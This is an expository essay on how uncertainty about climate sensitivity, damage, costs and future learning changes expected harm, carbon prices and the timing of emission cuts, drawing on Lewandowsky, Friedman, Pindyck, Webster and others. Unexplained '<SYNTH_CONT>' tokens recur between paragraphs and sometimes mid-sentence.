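With the narrow distribution, warming is almost certain to pass 2°C and almost certain not to pass 5°C, so more uncertainty lowers the probability of passing 2°C and raises the probability of passing 5°C. For these two distributions, the effect changes direction at about 3.2°C. Lewandowsky and colleagues prove that the wider distribution always has more probability above *some* temperature, but they do not try to identify it. Anyone worried about a particular tipping point needs to know whether it lies above or below that temperature.

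Most estimates of damage combine gradual losses with jumps. Suppose gradual damage equals T squared, and a jump at 2°C adds a further loss. Going from the narrow distribution to the wide one raises expected gradual damage by 5.56 units and reduces the chance of the jump by 41.6 percentage points. The extra uncertainty lowers total expected harm only if the jump adds more than about 13 units, which is over three times the gradual damage at 2°C (4 units). A modest jump at a low threshold would not overturn Lewandowsky's result.

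The effect at 2°C also depends on policy. In their companion article, Lewandowsky and colleagues simulated attempts to keep warming below a target such as 2°C by cutting emissions, and found that greater uncertainty made failure more likely. This is consistent with the table. If emissions continue, expected warming is above 2°C and greater uncertainty raises the chance of staying below it, but once cuts bring expected warming below 2°C, greater uncertainty raises the chance of exceeding it.

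### Catastrophes that either happen or do not

For some hazards, such as a dam collapse, the main uncertainty is whether a single terrible event will happen. Many estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe also take this form. Expected harm is then the probability of the event multiplied by the loss, so doubling the probability doubles the expected harm. Because this relationship is linear, more uncertainty about the probability does not raise expected harm if the average estimate stays the same.

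Suppose one engineer puts the chance that a dam will collapse at 1% and another puts it at 19%. An owner who trusts them equally can average their estimates, and expected harm is the same as if both had said 10%. Their disagreement may still be a good reason to inspect the dam.

The probability has to cover the whole period that matters. Suppose the engineers agree that the yearly chance of collapse is 1%. The chance of at least one collapse over a century is then about 63%. If the yearly chance is instead equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but the chance over a century drops to about 47%. A dam with a yearly risk of 1.9% will probably collapse well before the century is over, so the later years of high risk add little to the chance of a first collapse. In this example, uncertainty about the yearly risk lowers the expected harm from a first collapse.

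This creates a problem for Lewandowsky and colleagues' argument about expert disagreement. They imagine a group of experts who each give a probability that warming will exceed 4°C. The average probability stays at 0.2, while the standard deviation rises from 0.062 to 0.163. As the experts disagree more, high probabilities become more common, and Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that greater risks of passing the threshold become more likely.

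Greater disagreement among experts makes both high and low probabilities more common. When the experts disagree most, about 13% of them put the chance of reaching 4°C above 40%, while about 34% put it below 10%. A planner who gives every expert equal weight still gets 20%, so if the harm is a fixed loss at 4°C, the disagreement does not change expected harm.

They also tried the idea on a 1995 survey of climate experts, one of whom was very confident that climate sensitivity was low. Replacing randomly chosen experts with copies of this one usually increased the likelihood of an unacceptably high risk, by their measure. But an expert who is confident of low sensitivity gives a very low probability of passing a high threshold, so adding more such experts should normally lower both the average probability and expected harm. Their measure rises because the experts disagree more, even though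 the added opinions are reassuring.

Disagreement does raise expected harm when experts differ about the size of warming and damage is convex, meaning that each extra degree does more damage than the last. If one expert is certain of 2°C and another is certain of 4°C, a planner who trusts them equally faces an even chance of each, and the expected harm is greater than from a certain 3°C.

### Estimates that differ by factors of ten

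Experts on rare catastrophes often disagree by much more than the engineers did. Suppose three equally trusted experts give probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The middle estimate is 1%, but the average is 3.7%, so someone who plans around the middle estimate will understate expected harm by a factor of almost four.

Here more disagreement can raise expected harm, because it raises the average estimate. If the estimates were 0.5%, 1% and 2%, the average would be only about 1.2%. Widening the range by equal factors on each side raises the highest estimate by much more than it lowers the lowest. The lowest estimate cannot fall below zero, so it cannot offset a highest estimate several percentage points above the middle one.

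Almost all of the 3.7% comes from the expert who said 10%. If that expert revised the estimate to 5%, the average would fall to about 2%, whereas the average would hardly change if the expert who said 0.1% switched to zero. The planner should therefore examine the reasons for the highest estimate most closely. Giving each expert equal weight is also a judgement, and a poor one if the highest estimate is little more than a guess.

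### Warming that takes centuries

Climate sensitivity describes only how much the planet will eventually warm, but a government that discounts future losses also needs to know when. Roe and Bauman (2012), in *Climate sensitivity*, argue that the most extreme sensitivities matter less than they seem to, because the planet would take so long to reach the temperatures they imply.

Warming is slow partly because the deep ocean absorbs a great deal of heat before the surface finishes warming. A highly sensitive planet also sheds extra heat inefficiently, so it takes longer to come back into balance. In a simple model, the adjustment time increases with the square of climate sensitivity. If a planet with a sensitivity of 1.5°C completes 63% of its warming in 50 years, one with a sensitivity of 3°C takes 200 years to get that far, and one with a sensitivity of 15°C takes 5,000.

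Roe and Bauman simulated a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide and assumed that damage rises very steeply with warming, so that 6°C destroys half of all consumption. On the most extreme path they considered, the planet took about 250 years to reach 6°C. They found that people today should give up less than 1% of their consumption to avoid the damage. This result depends heavily on their assumptions that consumption grows by 2% a year without climate change and that future losses should be discounted by 6% a year because later generations will be richer. After 250 years on the most extreme path, people would consume 66 times as much as today, compared with 141 times without climate change.

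A doubling of carbon dioxide is much milder than what unchecked emissions could produce. When Roe and Bauman simulated continued high emissions, the median warming reached 4°C by 2100. People should now be willing to give up about 40% of their consumption under the steep damage curve, compared with 0.3% under a quadratic curve. So slow warming is no reason to think climate change is a minor problem. Roe and Bauman argue that uncertainty about the damage curve and economic growth matters more than the long tail of climate sensitivity.

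Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a more sensitive climate takes longer to settle, but argue that discounting is unlikely to overturn their result. A more sensitive climate also warms faster, so it reaches any given temperature sooner. If a $100 million loss comes before an $80 million loss, no discount rate can make it the smaller of the two.

This works for comparing one climate with another, but a wider spread adds mild climates as well as severe ones. The harm avoided in the mild climates may come earlier than most of the extra harm in the severe ones. Discounting can then reverse the result, as the invented figures below show.

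| Climate sensitivity | Damage this century | Damage later | Total without discounting | Total with later damage counted at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| High | 15 | 60 | 75 | 21 |
| Even chance of low or high | 7.5 | 30 | 37.5 | 10.5 |

High sensitivity causes more damage than medium sensitivity in both periods, as Lewandowsky's argument requires. Replacing medium sensitivity with an even chance of low or high sensitivity raises expected harm from 30 to 37.5 without discounting, but lowers it from 12 to 10.5 with discounting.

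Roe and Bauman's temperature paths for different climate sensitivities stay close together for the first few centuries, because the ocean delays warming most in the most sensitive climates. Each extra degree of sensitivity therefore adds less warming this century than the one before. Damage this century may level off as sensitivity rises, even if damage is convex in temperature.

*Carbon Prices, Preferences, and the Timing of Uncertainty* (Hogan and Wagner, 2020) tested how the timing of warming affects carbon prices in the DICE model. When climate sensitivity was known to be 3.1°C, the recommended carbon price for 2015 was $31 a tonne. Replacing this single value with five possible values, from 2.43°C to 16.15°C, raised the price to $35. When the high-sensitivity climates also warmed as slowly as Roe and Bauman said they should, the price fell to $29, slightly below the price with no uncertainty.

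The five values average about 3.6°C, so the uncertain case had a higher average as well as a wider spread, and the carbon price still fell. A carbon price reflects the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, not total expected harm, so this result does not directly refute Lewandowsky and colleagues, but it does show that they set discounting aside too quickly.

The choice of discounting method mattered far more in this model than the uncertainty did. When Hogan and Wagner changed one setting to give more weight to losses among richer future generations, the price with slow warming rose from $26 to $114.

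## From expected harm to how much to do

A government deciding how far to cut emissions needs to know how much harm one more tonne of carbon dioxide does, because cutting that tonne would prevent that harm. The total harm from warming can be enormous even if a further cut would prevent little of it. Uncertainty can also raise the total without changing how much a further cut would prevent.

### The marginal-benefit condition

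The *marginal benefit* of effort is the harm that one more unit of effort prevents. More effort is worth making as long as its expected marginal benefit is greater than its cost. If each further unit prevents less harm than the last, or costs more, the best level of effort is the point where the two are equal.

Write x for the amount of effort, S for the uncertain quantity, H(x, S) for the harm that remains and C(x) for the cost of the effort. The marginal benefit is the rate at which harm falls as effort rises:

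B(x, S) = −∂H/∂x.

At the best level of effort,

average of B(x, S) = C′(x),

where C′(x) is the cost of one more unit.

Jensen's inequality now applies to the marginal benefit, B, rather than to damage. If B is convex in S, a mean-preserving spread in S raises the average of B, and the best level of effort goes up. The spread leaves the best level unchanged if B is linear in S and lowers it if B is concave.

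Cutting emissions can pass this test. Suppose that damage, in arbitrary units, is the square of the product of climate sensitivity S and emissions, and that emissions equal 1 without any cuts. If a government cuts a share x of emissions, the remaining harm is S²(1 − x)² and the marginal benefit is 2S²(1 − x), which is convex in S. If the cuts cost 9x², the best cut is A/(A + 9), where A is the average of S².

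| Climate sensitivity (equal chances) | Expected harm without cuts | Best cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C for certain | 9 | 50% |
| 2°C or 4°C | 10 | 53% |
| 1°C or 5°C | 13 | 59% |

More uncertainty justifies more effort here, but not in proportion to the rise in expected harm. From the top row to the bottom row, expected harm rises by 44%, while the best cut rises by only nine percentage points, because each further cut costs more and prevents less harm.

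Now suppose the uncertainty is about natural changes in the climate. Emissions will cause exactly 3°C of warming if nobody cuts them, and nature will add or subtract 2°C with equal probability. Expected harm without cuts is again 13, but the best cut is still 50%. A cut prevents more harm if nature warms the planet and less if nature cools it, and the two differences cancel. Traeger (2021) notes in *Uncertainty in the Analytic Climate Economy* that uncertainty worked this way in an early generation of climate-economy models, where it made people worse off but didn't change the best policy.

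The two examples differ in how emissions cuts affect the spread. Climate sensitivity multiplies the effect of emissions, so halving emissions halves both the average and the spread of possible warming, but cuts don't change natural variation. In Traeger's own model, higher emissions make the future climate more uncertain, which is a further reason to cut them. Lewandowsky and colleagues also mention, in the second of their two 2014 papers, that limiting emissions reduces the effect of uncertainty.

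### A wall of the wrong height

Some safeguards are needless if the threat is mild and useless if it is extreme. Suppose a town's river banks can hold back floods of up to 2 m. A 3 m flood would do $10 million of damage and a 5 m flood $50 million. The town could build a wall that stops floods of up to 4 m, but a higher flood would pour over it and do as much damage as if the wall weren't there. The outcomes in each uncertain forecast below are equally likely.

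| Forecast | Expected harm without the wall | Expected harm the wall prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m for certain | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 m or 5 m | $25 million | $0 |
| 1.5 m for certain | $0 | $0 |
| No flood or 3 m | $5 million | $5 million |

If the wall costs $4 million, it is worth building if the town is sure of a 3 m flood. It is a waste of money if the flood will be either 1 m or 5 m, even though expected harm is more than twice as high in that case.

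In the last two rows, uncertainty is instead a reason to build the wall. A town that was sure of a 1.5 m flood would not need the wall, but if it might face either no flood or a 3 m one, the wall is barely worth building. The wall's benefit rises and then falls as floods get higher, so the effect of uncertainty depends on the average flood height expected.

In the second row, the town may still have good reason to act. A 6 m wall would prevent all $25 million of expected harm and might be worth a much higher price. Uncertainty can therefore be a reason to choose a bigger safeguard over a smaller one.

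### The chance of missing a 2°C target

In their second paper, Lewandowsky and colleagues used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values from a distribution and works out the result of each, to find that greater uncertainty makes efforts to stay below 2°C more likely to fail. In a conference abstract, they define failure as exceeding the *carbon budget*, the total carbon that people can ever emit without passing the target.

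*Climate Uncertainty and Emission Cuts*, a Shaping Tomorrow's World blog post, describes a simulation of this kind. At each level of spread, the simulation drew 1,000 values for climate sensitivity from a lognormal distribution with a fixed average of 2.75°C. It then used published equations to calculate the carbon budget for 2°C of warming for each value. With almost no uncertainty, the budget was about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, of which people had already emitted 346 billion.

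As the spread grew, the average budget went up. This is Jensen's inequality again. The budget is a convex function of sensitivity, because a very insensitive climate allows enormous emissions. But the smallest budgets shrank, and the share of draws in which people had already used up the whole budget rose from zero to more than 8%.

dana1981 (2014), in *The climate change uncertainty monster*, a post on the website Skeptical Science, compares this to a household that has spent $1,000 by the middle of the month without knowing its exact budget. If the budget is between $1,900 and $2,100, the household is fine so far. If it is anywhere between $500 and $3,500, the household may already have overspent.

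The comparison explains the result well, but it also shows that the same effort can reduce equal risks of failure by very different amounts. Suppose every budget in each range is equally likely and the household plans to spend $2,000. The chance of overspending is 50% with either range. Spending $10 less lowers that chance by five percentage points with the narrow range, but by only a third of a point with the wide one.

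The blog post ends by calling for immediate emission cuts as the only escape from uncertainty. In the 8% of cases it emphasises, however, cuts could not keep warming below 2°C without also removing carbon from the air. If the only aim is to stay below 2°C, cuts are as useless in those cases as the town's wall is against a 5 m flood. They are still worth making if 4°C is much worse than 3°C, as it surely is. The argument for cuts then depends on damage that keeps accelerating beyond the target, not on the chance of missing it.

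Lewandowsky and colleagues propose applying their result to policy through a *safe minimum standard*, which limits the risk of passing a temperature threshold to the most that a society will tolerate. As a further reason to distrust cost-benefit analysis, they cite research finding that it would have blocked several public-health rules, including limits on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride that probably saved many lives.

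A safe minimum standard does set a level of effort, but how uncertainty changes that level depends on how much risk is tolerated. The table below assumes that peak warming is proportional to both sensitivity and total emissions. It keeps the average sensitivity of 2.75°C, the lognormal distribution, and the budget of 1,000 billion tonnes if sensitivity equals that average.

| Tolerated chance of exceeding 2°C | Total emissions allowed, standard deviation 0.5°C | Total emissions allowed, standard deviation 1.5°C |
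|---|---|---|
| 10% | 810 billion tonnes | 590 billion tonnes |
| 50% | 1,020 billion tonnes | 1,140 billion tonnes |

The wider spread cuts the amount that can still be emitted (after the 346 billion tonnes already emitted) almost in half if we tolerate a 10% risk of dangerous warming, but slightly increases it if we tolerate a 50% risk. Most people would want better than even odds of avoiding dangerous warming, so the 10% row is closer to what Lewandowsky and colleagues have in mind. But a strict standard can be impossible to meet, as a 5% limit on risk already would be at the widest spread in the blog post.

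In *Scientists unmask the climate uncertainty monster*, the University of Bristol's press release for the two papers, Lewandowsky concluded that people can never be too uncertain about the climate to act. This is a reasonable reply to people who treat uncertainty as a sufficient excuse for continued emissions. But it goes too far as a general rule, because whether people are too uncertain to act depends on the action and on what they are uncertain about.

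### Uncertain costs and side effects

The same test applies to uncertainty about the cost of action, but with the opposite result. If the marginal cost of effort is convex in the uncertain quantity, more uncertainty lowers the best level of effort.

Often the marginal cost is a straight line. Suppose that a clean power station will cost either $5 billion or $15 billion, with equal probability. A government that has to commit itself before finding out, and that cares only about the expected cost, should treat this like a certain $10 billion. The uncertainty is then no reason to build fewer power stations. (If the government could find out first, the value of waiting would come into it, which is a separate matter.)

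Side effects may behave more like climate damage. Suppose that, in the example where the best cut was 50%, the cost of 9x² is replaced by side effects equal to (hx)², where h measures how harmful the remedy is. If h is certainly 3, nothing changes. If h is equally likely to be 1 or 5, the average of h² rises from 9 to 13, and the best cut depends on which uncertainties are present.

| What is uncertain | Best level of effort |
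|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Only the threat (S is 1 or 5) | 59% |
| Only the remedy (h is 1 or 5) | 41% |
| Both | 50% |

If convex damage is a reason for stronger action against a poorly understood threat, it is also a reason for caution about a poorly understood remedy. This matters little for insulating houses, whose side effects are familiar and limited, but much more for a drastic or untested intervention, where a large dose may do far more harm than a small one.

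### When damage is largest in the richest futures

Marginal benefit also depends on how wealthy its recipients are. Preventing $100 of damage is worth more to a poor society than to a rich one, and nobody knows how rich societies will be in a century.

Suppose that future income will be either half or one and a half times its expected level, and that climate damage is a share of income proportional to the square of climate sensitivity, S. Suppose also that people's coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, so an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the income. The value of one more unit of emission cuts is then proportional to S² divided by income. In the table, uncertain sensitivity means an even chance of 2°C or 4°C.

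| Future income and climate sensitivity | Value of one more unit of cuts |
|---|---|
| Both certain | 9 |
| Income uncertain, sensitivity certain | 12 |
| Both uncertain and unrelated | 13.3 |
| Both uncertain, hotter if richer | 9.3 |
| Both uncertain, hotter if poorer | 17.3 |

When hotter futures are also richer, adding uncertainty about sensitivity lowers the value of cuts from 12 to 9.3, even though damage is convex. In simulations, Freeman and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in the total amount society would pay to avoid warming.

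In *The risk-adjusted carbon price*, van der Ploeg and van den Bremer (2021) separate two effects, which they call insurance and exposure, that arise when good news for the economy comes with higher temperatures. The insurance effect lowers the best carbon price because richer people need less protection. The exposure effect raises it because a richer economy has more to lose. The insurance effect is larger if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is above 1.

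They give examples in both directions. A volcanic eruption cools the planet and hurts the economy, so it links cool futures with poor ones. A pandemic such as Covid-19 can make people poorer while leaving food supplies and health systems more vulnerable to the climate, which is a reason for a higher carbon price. They also summarize earlier work by Dietz and colleagues, in which faster technological progress makes people richer but can also increase emissions. The link between wealth and emissions would weaken if the new technology were clean.

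Uncertainty about growth matters even when it is unrelated to temperature. In the table, it raised the value of cuts from 9 to 12. Van der Ploeg and van den Bremer find that this uncertainty raises the carbon price if people dislike uneven consumption over time strongly enough (a coefficient above 1), and otherwise lowers it.

### How much uncertainty changes the carbon price

The *social cost of carbon* is the expected harm from emitting one more tonne today, discounted and added up over the future. If emissions are the only market failure, it is also the best carbon price. Estimates of how uncertainty changes the social cost of carbon therefore also show how it changes the reward for cutting emissions.

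In Traeger's model, uncertainty always raises the carbon price, by about 50% with standard settings. Uncertainty about how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide is a major cause of the increase. Uncertainty about how much carbon stays in the air hardly matters, because each further tonne in the air traps less extra heat than the last. This offsets much of the effect of damage rising faster as the planet warms.

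The size of the increase depends heavily on how much weight people give to the future. Traeger's standard setting discounts the welfare of later generations by 1.4% a year simply because they come later, and gives a price of almost $150 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Halving that rate raises the price to more than $600, and uncertainty accounts for close to three quarters of that price. Traeger finds that uncertainty makes the old dispute about discounting more important, whereas the economist Martin Weitzman had hoped that extreme climate risks would make it irrelevant.

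Van der Ploeg and van den Bremer derive a formula with a separate adjustment for each kind of uncertainty. The adjustment for climate sensitivity is larger if the distribution is wider or has a longer upper tail, if damage is more convex in temperature, and if people discount the future less. It can be positive even when total damage rises linearly with the amount of carbon in the air. Each tonne then does the same harm as the one before, but the size of that harm is uncertain and can still accelerate as sensitivity rises. Whether uncertainty justifies more effort therefore depends on how harm curves with the uncertain quantity, which here is sensitivity rather than carbon. The formula leaves out tipping points and any learning about the climate.

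Other models give smaller increases or none. Traeger reports that Rudik and Lemoine found a much smaller effect using the full DICE model. In the work by Hogan and Wagner described earlier, the carbon price ended slightly below its level without uncertainty once they assumed that very sensitive climates also warm slowly. Slow warming can make the discounted harm from a tonne of emissions level off as climate sensitivity rises, and the marginal benefit of cuts is then no longer convex.

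However, DICE may have had the timing wrong. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reports that testing the 2016 version against comprehensive climate models revealed errors in the settings of its climate component. Some comparisons also use the wrong baseline. They hold the most likely sensitivity fixed and let the average rise, so part of any increase in the price comes from the higher average.

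The most dramatic recent estimate concerns disagreement about values, not uncertainty about the climate. In *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, Dong, Tol and Wang (2025) used survey data on the patience and risk attitudes of 79,273 people in 76 countries to calculate a carbon price for each person. The average was $31 per tonne of carbon, or about $8 per tonne of carbon dioxide, nearly six times the price for someone with average preferences. Under one alternative damage curve, in which warming brings benefits at first and losses later, the ratio was almost 200.

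The cause is again convexity. A slightly more patient person may want a much higher carbon price, but a very impatient person's price cannot fall below zero, so the most patient people dominate the average. Whether a government should average people's prices is a political question. Half of the respondents had a price below $7 per tonne of carbon, so a majority would vote against the $31 average.

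## Whether to act now or wait for better evidence

A government that has worked out how much to spend on a hazard still has to decide when to spend it. Even if prevention is well worth its price today, waiting ten years can be better if the government will know by then whether prevention is needed.

### The two-period example

Friedman argues that governments should wait because they can decide again later, when they know more. He compares this to a wartime problem in which statisticians advised American officials to test a fixed number of rounds from each batch of ammunition. In his illustration, an inspector tests 10,000 rounds and rejects the batch if more than 50 are duds. A navy captain saw that if the first 51 rounds were all duds, nobody needed to test the rest. The mathematician Abraham Wald then worked out when an inspector should stop. Friedman wants governments to revise climate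 policy similarly, as each year's evidence comes in. The comparison does not in itself favour delay, though, because Wald's rule also sets the point at which the inspector should stop testing and act.

An invented example illustrates the value of waiting. A hazard will cause either no harm or 100 units of harm, with equal probability, and everyone will find out which in the next period. Prevention costs 30 units now or later, with no discounting. Expected harm is 50 units, so paying 30 now is better than never acting.

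Waiting may be better still. Half the time the hazard turns out to be harmless and the government pays nothing. Otherwise it pays 30, so the expected cost of waiting is 15, which is 15 less than acting now. That saving is the *option value* of waiting, the value of keeping the choice open until more is known.

But harm may build up during the wait. Suppose that, if the hazard is real, L units of the harm become unavoidable by the next period and prevention can stop only the rest. The expected cost of waiting is then 15 + L/2, so waiting is better than acting now only if L is below 30.

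That limit also depends on whether the government can recover its spending and whether the evidence arrives. If the government can recover half the cost of prevention when the hazard proves harmless, acting now costs 30 − ½ × 15 = 22.5 on average. If the evidence does not arrive, the government still faces even odds in the next period and has to pay 30 anyway.

| Situation | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Waiting is better if L is below |
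|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing recoverable, evidence certain to arrive | 30 | 15 + L/2 | 30 |
| Half the cost recoverable, evidence certain to arrive | 22.5 | 15 + L/2 | 15 |
| Full cost recoverable, evidence certain to arrive | 15 | 15 + L/2 | never better |
| Nothing recoverable, one-in-five chance that evidence arrives | 30 | 27 + L/2 | 6 |

The case for waiting is therefore strong when prevention is expensive to reverse, the evidence will come soon, and little harm occurs in the meantime, but it can fail if any one of these conditions isn't met.

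Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive here, even when expected harm stays at 50. If the harm will be either 40 or 60, prevention is worth its cost of 30 in both cases, so better evidence would not change the decision and waiting for it has no value. If the harm will be 20 or 80, the government would rather accept a harm of 20 than pay 30 to prevent it, so the option value of waiting is 5, before subtracting any harm that becomes locked in during the wait. If the harm will be 0 or 100, the option value is 15.

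Lewandowsky and Friedman can both be right, because the same uncertainty can raise the expected harm of carrying on as before and the value of learning more before paying for prevention.

### Lasting harm and sunk costs

Two kinds of irreversibility are at work in the example, and they pull in opposite directions.

One consideration is that some harm is irreversible, which the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed in 1974, as did Claude Henry. A landowner who leaves an old forest standing can still clear it later, but cannot undo the clearing. If better evidence about the forest's value is coming, keeping that choice open is worth something, and leaving this value out of the calculation leads to too much clearing.

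Spending on prevention can also be irreversible. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of coal-burning power companies that have to install scrubbers to clean their smoke. If the pollution turns out to matter less than people feared, the companies can't recover the money. The economist Charles Kolstad made the same point about climate policy, noting that a society that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low cannot instantly get rid of the equipment. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is therefore biased towards early action when it ignores these sunk costs, and against early action when it ignores lasting harm.

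*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001), an earlier paper, gives a numerical example of both. A policy costs $2 billion and permanently ends emissions of a pollutant that builds up in the environment and decays by 2% a year. Each ton of the accumulated pollutant does $20 of harm a year. In ten years that figure will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The government can adopt the policy now, or wait ten years and adopt it only if the harm rises to $30 a ton. The table shows the net benefit of each choice, compared with never acting.

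| Case | Act now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $0.50 billion | $0.59 billion |
| Pollutant decays by only 1% a year | $1.00 billion | $0.84 billion |
| Harm per ton will be $0 or $40 | $0.50 billion | $1.01 billion |
| Government can recover 90% of the cost | $0.68 billion | $0.59 billion |

With the original figures, acting now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is still slightly better. Acting now becomes the better choice if the pollution is more persistent or if the government can largely undo the policy.

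The row with the wider range shows what Pindyck calls a "good news principle". The average harm per ton is unchanged, but waiting is now worth twice as much as acting. The government gains from waiting only if the news is good, because only then does it avoid spending money it would regret. The less harm there is in the good outcome, the more the government would have regretted the spending.

Pindyck also let the government choose how much to cut, with each further cut costing more than the last. Waiting was again slightly better, but acting now was better when the first cuts were much cheaper. Friedman similarly would take cheap precautions at once and hold back on expensive ones. Pindyck's model exaggerates the conflict between acting and waiting because its government can act only once, while a real government can make the cheap cuts now and decide on the others later.

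Although carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, a country that emits ten tonnes too many this decade can make up for it by emitting ten tonnes fewer in the next. This is impossible only if bad news calls for a cut larger than everything the country still emits. Webster (2000) reports in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy* that Kolstad and the economists Alistair and David Ulph found that this did not happen in their climate models, so the irreversibility of emissions had no effect on the best first step.

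That assumption is less safe than it was. In some runs of the carbon-budget simulation described earlier, people had already used up the budget for 2°C. Later emissions cuts also cannot bring back an extinct species or quickly rebuild an ice sheet.

*Option values and the timing of climate policy*, a 2003 working paper, combines both kinds of irreversibility in one model and includes the cost of changing pace later. In the model, early action is better if the value of avoiding lasting climate harm, plus the cost of catching up after a slow start, exceeds the value of avoiding premature investment, plus the cost of adjusting after starting too fast.

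Whether the irreversibility of climate harm outweighs the benefit of waiting is an empirical question. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, studies with realistic settings usually find that it does, which favours introducing a carbon tax soon. Waiting can be better if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly.

### How expected learning affects today's effort

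Most decisions are about how much to do now, with a chance to adjust later. Should a society that expects better evidence do more or less now than one that expects none?

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a general condition for how the prospect of better evidence should affect emissions today. In his condition, c is today's emissions, p is the set of probabilities the government will hold once the evidence is in, and J(c, p) is the value of the best future it can then achieve. The derivative ∂J/∂c is the effect of slightly higher emissions today on that value. The prospect of better evidence justifies lower emissions today if ∂J/∂c is concave in p, and higher emissions if it is convex.

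This is Jensen's inequality applied to beliefs. Someone who now gives a hazard a 50% chance might move to 45% or 55% after a weak study, but to 10% or 90% after a strong one. The average is 50% either way, so better evidence spreads out future beliefs without changing their average.

Epstein's condition is hard to use because in many climate models ∂J/∂c is neither concave nor convex throughout. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a more usable condition for a simple case in which people consume a product now and later. Part of what they consume now remains in the environment, and nobody yet knows how toxic it is. Scientists will report on its toxicity before people decide how much to consume later.

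Expecting that report affects consumption today in two ways. People can expect to be better off later because they will be able to respond to the news, so they worry less about the future and are more willing to consume now. But responding to the news also makes their future consumption less predictable, which leads cautious people to consume less now.

The balance depends on two features of people's preferences. Let v(c) be the welfare that people get from consumption c, and let each prime mark stand for a derivative:

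- *Absolute risk aversion*, A = −v″/v′, measures how strongly people dislike a gamble.
- *Absolute prudence*, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly people save in response to a riskier future.

Gollier and colleagues show that expecting better evidence justifies more prevention now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

The standard utility function in economics makes this easier to judge. It is

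v(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Here A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so P is greater than 2A only if γ is less than 1.

| γ | Effect of expecting better evidence on prevention today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | More prevention |
| 1 (v is then the logarithm of c) | No effect |
| 2 | Less prevention |

In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, better evidence cut today's consumption of the product from 10 units to 4, and to below 2 when people could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed naturally. With γ at 1, better evidence had no effect unless removal was limited in this way, in which case sufficiently good evidence justified more prevention. With γ at 2 and the same limit, better evidence could raise or lower consumption.

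Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so nobody can be confident that it is below 1. They also suggest that learning often had little effect in climate models because many of them used a γ of 1.

This makes the expectation of learning a weak basis for the precautionary principle, but it does not show that people should wait. The theorem compares a society that expects evidence with an otherwise identical one that does not. With γ at 2, the society that expects evidence should do somewhat less now than the other, but that could still be a great deal. The condition also guarantees this result only in special cases, such as small risks, hazards with just two possible levels of harm, or a family of utility functions that includes the standard one.

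### When learning makes no difference today

Suppose that cutting a tonne of emissions this year costs $20 and prevents either nothing or $60 of harm, with equal probability. Scientists will discover which by next year. The cut is still worth making now. Their findings can guide decisions about next year's emissions, but they will come too late for this year's tonne, which will already be in the air. Skipping the cut would save $20 but give up $30 of expected benefit.

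The two-period example gave a different result because prevention, once bought, didn't need to be bought again. A sea wall or a new power station works the same way. Running an existing gas plant instead of an existing coal plant for a year is closer to the $20 tonne, so waiting has little or no value.

Webster states the general rule. Let x₁ be emissions now, x₂ emissions later and C₂ the total cost in the later period, including climate damage. If

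∂²C₂/∂x₁∂x₂ = 0,

today's choice does not change what one more unit of emissions costs or saves later. The best choice today is then the same whether or not scientists learn anything in between. Today's emissions can still add to later damage, as long as they do not alter the effect of later emissions.

This qualifies Friedman's advice that if each tonne certainly does at least $5 of harm, any cut that costs less than $5 a tonne is worth making now, while more expensive ones might wait. For a measure that a government can stop at no cost and that does not affect its later choices, $5 is too low a ceiling, and the government should use the average estimate of harm instead. A stricter test makes sense only for spending that the government could not recover.

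Webster tested the rule in a large climate-economy model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with one decision for the 2010s and another for the rest of the century. For almost any plausible set of probabilities, the best first decision was the same whether or not more would be learned before the second, because the model linked the two decisions only weakly. With standard settings, the best first decision was to set no limit on emissions, so the finding does not support early cuts either.

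Once Webster assumed that early limits make clean technology cheaper, the prospect of learning more did matter, and it could justify either stricter or looser limits today. It favours stricter limits if damage is probably low but has a small chance of being very high, because the main regret would be having done too little. If damage is probably high but has a small chance of being low, the main regret would be having spent too much, which favours looser limits.

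Webster concludes that people who argue about waiting mostly disagree about the size of the damage and the cost of cuts. Those who want to wait tend to believe that damage will be small and cuts expensive, while those who want to act tend to believe the reverse, and both can make their case without considering what might be learned later.

### Cutting emissions in order to learn

A government's actions can also speed up learning. In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (2014), van Wijnbergen and Willems use this idea to argue that people who doubt that humans are causing global warming should want to cut emissions.

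Suppose one theory is that natural causes are warming the planet by 0.2°C a decade, regardless of emissions. Another is that warming is proportional to emissions and amounts to 0.2°C a decade at today's level. If emissions stay the same, both theories predict the same warming, so another decade of data would not distinguish them. If emissions fall by half, the first theory still predicts 0.2°C a decade, but the second predicts 0.1°C.

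Raising emissions by half would be just as informative, since the theories would then predict 0.2°C and 0.3°C. But if the higher figure were right, people would have to live with the extra gas. Cutting emissions is the safer experiment because people can always burn the remaining fuel later. Van Wijnbergen and Willems find that a doubter should sometimes cut more than someone who is already convinced, because only the doubter has something to learn.

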